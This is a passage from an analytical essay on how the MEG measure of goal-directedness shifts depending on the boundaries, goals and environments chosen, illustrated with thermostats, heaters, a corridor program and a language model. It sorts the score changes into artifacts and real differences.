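A third test is to check whether a system that plainly controls nothing gets the same score. MacDermott and colleagues' proof that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect doesn't rule this out, because it takes the analyst's choice of decisions as given. If the analyst counts the temperature of an unheated cellar as the cellar's decision, the cellar "affects" its temperature by definition.

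With temperature as the target, widening the boundary from a disconnected switch to the whole cellar raises the score from zero to 0.693, while widening it from a working thermostat to the whole heated room raises the score from 0.347 to 0.693. The cellar gains more even though its switch is disconnected, so the gain can't be evidence of control. A mouse that wanders over a cheese-covered floor gets the same undeserved rise when the analyst counts getting cheese as one of its decisions. A program that repeats a single word likewise gets the maximum score when its own text is the target.

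The test can mislead unless everything inside the new boundary is inert. A perfect checker that picks from five random guesses still raises the score from zero to 0.328, because it would pick a different guess if a different answer were right. If the checker also picks at random, the delivered answer scores zero.

Copies pass the control test. If the program's turn had no effect on its reward, a perfect notebook would leave the program's score at zero. The control test therefore can't replace the copy test.

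### Changing the climate

The last test is to change the surroundings and see whether the score holds. MacDermott and colleagues think that scoring under interventions might separate "true" goals, which would still predict behaviour when circumstances change, from spurious ones that happen to fit. They leave this to future work, but the thermostat is simple enough to try it on.

The table uses the signed variant of MEG, which is negative when a system does worse than a uniformly random policy. The goal is comfort when scoring the thermostats and heaters, and warmth when scoring the rooms. The percentages are how often the reading is cold or, for the rooms, how often the weather is cold.

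| System | 70% cold | 50% cold | 30% cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat, perfect heater | +0.693 | +0.693 | +0.693 |
| Working thermostat and 90% heater, signal summed out | +0.368 | +0.368 | +0.368 |
| Stuck heater, modelled with sight of the reading | +0.082 | 0 | −0.082 |
| Stuck heater, modelled without sight of the reading | +0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| Heated room | +0.693 | +0.693 | +0.693 |
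| Unheated room | −0.082 | 0 | +0.082 |
| Cellar | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

The working thermostat keeps its score because it responds to each reading, however common that reading is. Among policies that don't depend on the reading, the stuck heater's "always on" is the best in the coldest climate and the worst in the warmest, though the heater behaves the same way in both.

The unsigned score does not show this reversal. It goes from 0.693 to zero and back to 0.693, so an analyst who tried only the coldest and warmest climates would conclude that the heater had passed. The signed variant shows the reversal only if the analyst chooses the utility function in one climate and keeps it in the others.

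Giving the heater the reading as an input makes its score less misleading here, but that also depends on the climate. If 99% of readings were cold, the stuck heater would keep the room comfortable 99% of the time and score 0.637 even with that input. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning. If too few training situations separate the intended goal from a proxy, a policy that always pursues the proxy can still be close to optimal in training. An analyst can't use a score from such an environment to distinguish the two goals, whichever boundary they choose.

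The same test works on a language model. Suppose a model answers A to every two-option question, and A is right 70% of the time. It scores 0.082 if the analyst counts the model as seeing the question and 0.693 if not, the same as the stuck heater. If someone reorders the options so that A is right only 30% of the time, both scores turn negative.

In the corridor, with the 90% memory outside the agent, the program scores 0.693 whether 50% or 70% of cues point left. But if 95% of cues point left, always turning left succeeds more often than following the memory. The program still follows its memory, so its score falls to 0.459. With the memory summed out, the score is lower but doesn't depend on the mix of cues. It stays at 0.368 because the program still turns correctly on 90% of trips, whether the cue points left or right.

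The heated room and the cellar both keep their scores in every climate, so changing the weather doesn't show which of them is controlling its temperature. To find out, someone has to disturb the temperature itself. Perceptual control theory is the view that behaviour serves to keep perceptions at desired values. Its procedure for identifying control, according to an article in The Psychologist, is to disturb what a system perceives in various ways and observe which actions follow.

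Suppose someone opens a window in the heated room during a random half of the hours, and the thermostat runs the heater longer to compensate. The room stays warm and still scores 0.693. If someone instead lights a stove in the cellar during half of the hours, the cellar is warm half the time and scores zero. A room warmed only by a bakery below it would also drop to zero if the open window cooled it.

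We can't interpret the result of the climate test until we have decided which changes a goal should survive, and how large a change is fair is a matter of judgement. Any heater would be too weak in a cold enough winter, but that wouldn't show that the thermostat had never regulated the room.

### The shifts sorted

Each row lists one change from the thermostat, the corridor and cliff examples, or the language model, along with the test or check that helps most in deciding whether the shift in score is an artifact or reflects a real difference. "Climate" means any change in the surroundings.

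| Change | Scores before and after | Deciding test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect heater or notebook added as a decision | 0.693 → 1.386 | Copy | Artifact |
| Three identical samples scored separately instead of once | 0.082 → 0.247 | Copy | Artifact |
| 90% heater or memory added as a decision | 0.693 → 0.989 | Copy | The errors are real, but the rise is an artifact |
| Ten noisy memory steps added as decisions | 0.693 → 5.59 | Copy | Same |
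| Thermostat merged with 90% heater, or 90% memory summed out | 0.693 → 0.368 | Copy | Real |
| Ten-step memory summed out | 0.693 → 0.062 | Copy | Real |
| Errors in a note counted as the agent's | 1.386 → 0.989 | Copy | Real |
| Random moves counted as the mouse's, or as the cliff walker's | 0.693 → 0.368, or 1.386 → 0.317 | Copy | Real |
| Slips on the ledge counted as the mouse's (signed) | −0.693 → +0.128 | Copy | Real, but the mouse now makes a different choice |
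| Model's reasoning summed out | 0.693 → 0.082 | Copy | Real |
| Search tool that works 80% of the time included | 1.758 → 1.094 | Copy | Real |
| Search tool that never works included | 0 → 0.105 | Sign of the score | Real, but a failure |
| Perfect checker included | 0.768 → 1.480 | Control | Real |
| Whole heated room, or whole cellar, scored for its temperature | 0.347 → 0.693, or 0 → 0.693 | Control | Artifact |
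| Weather added to the unheated room's targets | 0 → 0.693 | Control | Artifact |
| Model's text made its own target | Up to the ceiling | Control | Artifact |
| Stuck heater scored instead of the thermostat's signal | 0 → 0.082 | Climate | Artifact |
| Reading hidden from the stuck heater | 0.082 → 0.693 | Climate | Artifact |
| Program also counted as seeing the cue at the fork | 1.386 → 0.693 | Check for a channel | Real only if the channel exists |
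| Samples counted as seeing earlier samples | 0.247 → 0.171 | Check for a channel | Artifact, because they can't |
| Cue left out of the model | 0.693 → 0 | Experiment | Modelling error |
| Reasoning tokens, or the checker's choice, added as decisions | Raw score unchanged, normalised score falls | Normalising | Artifact of normalising |
| Three samples replaced by their majority | 0.247 → 0.171, but normalised 0.119 → 0.247 | None | Mixed |
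| Two-option answer scored as one of 100,000 tokens | 0.082 → 7.448 | None | Unclear |
| "On" made the stuck heater's only option | 0.082 → 0 | None | Unclear |
| Comfort replaced by complaints about cold | 0.693 → 0.347 | None | Different goal, same boundary |

Absorbed noise is the clearest kind of real difference. When a search tool fails, its user gets wrong answers however well the model chose its query, so the whole system is less reliable than the model. The difference made by the information a checker adds is just as real.

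When the analyst changes only what information counts as available to a decision, the tests can't show whether the shift in score is an artifact, so someone has to inspect the hardware or the code. Comparing the corridor program with programs that use a camera is fair if it has a camera that could show it the cue from the fork. Otherwise, the comparison is with a machine that doesn't exist. Records of behaviour may not reveal whether the program has such a camera, because a program that ignores its camera behaves exactly like one without a camera.

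Taking a majority vote over three samples lowers the total score but raises the score per decision. The total falls because the majority answer discards the evidence in how many samples agreed, and the score per decision rises because the majority answer is right more often than any one sample. Both changes reflect real properties of the same system, and the other three tests give no reason to prefer either score. Random samples score zero before and after the vote, and if the samples are independent, none of the change comes from copying.

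The token-level score is hard to classify because the extra options are real and the model does stick to A and B, but this is weak evidence that it is trying to be right. If the coin-tossing model's designers doubled its vocabulary by adding tokens it never used, its score would rise from 5.063 to 5.410. The stuck heater raises the opposite problem. Whether "off" is one of its options depends on whether we mean the heater as it was built or as it is now.

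All four tests assume that the analyst can write down a causal model without loops. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice that smell the same cheese, observe each other's decisions and move at the same moment. Each decision depends on the other, so the probabilities no longer factor into one term per variable. Counting the second mouse as part of the first one's environment would avoid the loop, but only by assuming that the second mouse doesn't respond to the first. If the second mouse might be bluffing, the first has to reason about what the second expects it to do. Rajcic and Søgaard note that game-theoretic methods can handle such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

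### Is every score relative to a frame?

Even without the artifacts, a single system can have several legitimate scores, as Abel and colleagues would expect. They start from a definition of agency that requires a system to have a boundary separating it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each of these four conditions depends on a prior choice, and they call these choices together a reference frame.

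In Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, the stick could count as part of the person or as part of the world. A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its own motion in a way that a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is not, but the result of a causal test depends on which variables are in the model. Goals are not fixed either, because a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. A policy that never changes but gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change of policy does. An observer can also describe a thermostat's boundary and goal in several ways.

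The stuck heater, with its three possible scores, is the best example supporting their view. All three models correctly predict that it will stay on, so no record of its behaviour could show which score is true.

Frames can be wrong, and some are better than others for a given purpose. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame "arbitrary", which is too strong for several of the worked examples. A model of the corridor that omits the cue wrongly predicts what happens when someone forces the program to turn left. Whether a wire runs from a sensor to a heater is also a question of fact.

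They leave open how to choose a frame. One suggestion they draw from Dennett is to prefer the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power. Picking the boundary with the highest MEG score would be a bad way to do this, because it would favour ten segments of wire over one and hide the reading from the stuck heater. Any such rule would first need tests like the ones above to rule out scores of this kind.

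Statistics alone don't provide a neutral way to find the boundary. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates part of a model from the rest, so that anyone who knows the blanket learns nothing more about the inside from the outside. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* warns against confusing its use as a tool for inference with the claim that it marks the physical boundary between an agent and its environment. In a chain of relays, for example, anyone who knows what one relay passed on learns nothing more about the mouse's move from the relays before it. This is true of every relay, so the statistics don't determine where the mouse begins.

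Scores can differ between frames without contradicting each other. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one velocity to the other. Similarly, anyone with the full causal model of the thermostat and its 90% heater can calculate both 0.693 and 0.368. They need the full model because the thermostat's own score doesn't show how reliable its heater is.

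### Do different scores conflict?

MacDermott and colleagues read a score as the evidence that a set of variables provides, so two scores for one system can be relevant to different questions without either correcting the other. The strongest case for this is the search tool that works 11.1% of the time, where the queries score 1.758 nats and the answers score zero. An engineer who wants to know whether the model is trying to find the right answer needs the score for the queries, while a customer who wants to know whether the service is any better than guessing needs the score for the answers.

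Their CliffWorld results give another example, with the boundary fixed and the goal varied. When the goal region was four squares long, the optimal policy scored 18.9 nats for the environment's reward but an average of 35.4 for the best-fitting utility functions their searches found. The policy kept heading for the nearest part of the region, so a narrower goal predicted it better. The two scores are compatible because the policy is stronger evidence for the narrow goal than for the broad one.

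The evidential reading is less convincing for copies. The notebook's 1.386 nats are correct as a comparison with a program that writes and turns at random. But the extra 0.693 nats are evidence only against the notebook's contents being random, which nobody who sees a working notebook seriously suspects. They don't measure how strongly the system pursues its goal.

A critic may reply that if redescribing a system can raise its score, the score doesn't measure a property of the system, which is close to Rajcic and Søgaard's position. The ten-step memory example supports this objection, because the same walk down the same corridor scores 0.062, 0.693 or 5.59 nats depending on how the system is described. A company could truthfully report whichever score made its product look harmless or impressive.

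A score can depend on where the boundary is drawn and still describe something real, so the objection is weaker than it seems. A city's population density also depends on where the city limits are drawn, and a council could raise it by leaving out the parks, but once the limits are set, density is a fact about people and land. Counting every resident twice would be a mistake wherever the limits were. The memory's scores of 0.062 and 0.693 are like densities for two different city limits, while most of the 5.59 comes from counting the same message again at every step.

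Rajcic and Søgaard accept the measures as useful heuristics if researchers state the assumptions prominently and keep to settings where those assumptions are appropriate. They would rather put systems in realistic simulations and watch how their behaviour holds up under varying constraints, looking for features such as persistence. The climate test does something similar. The stuck heater scores +0.693 in one climate and −0.693 in another, so a score from a single environment is not enough.
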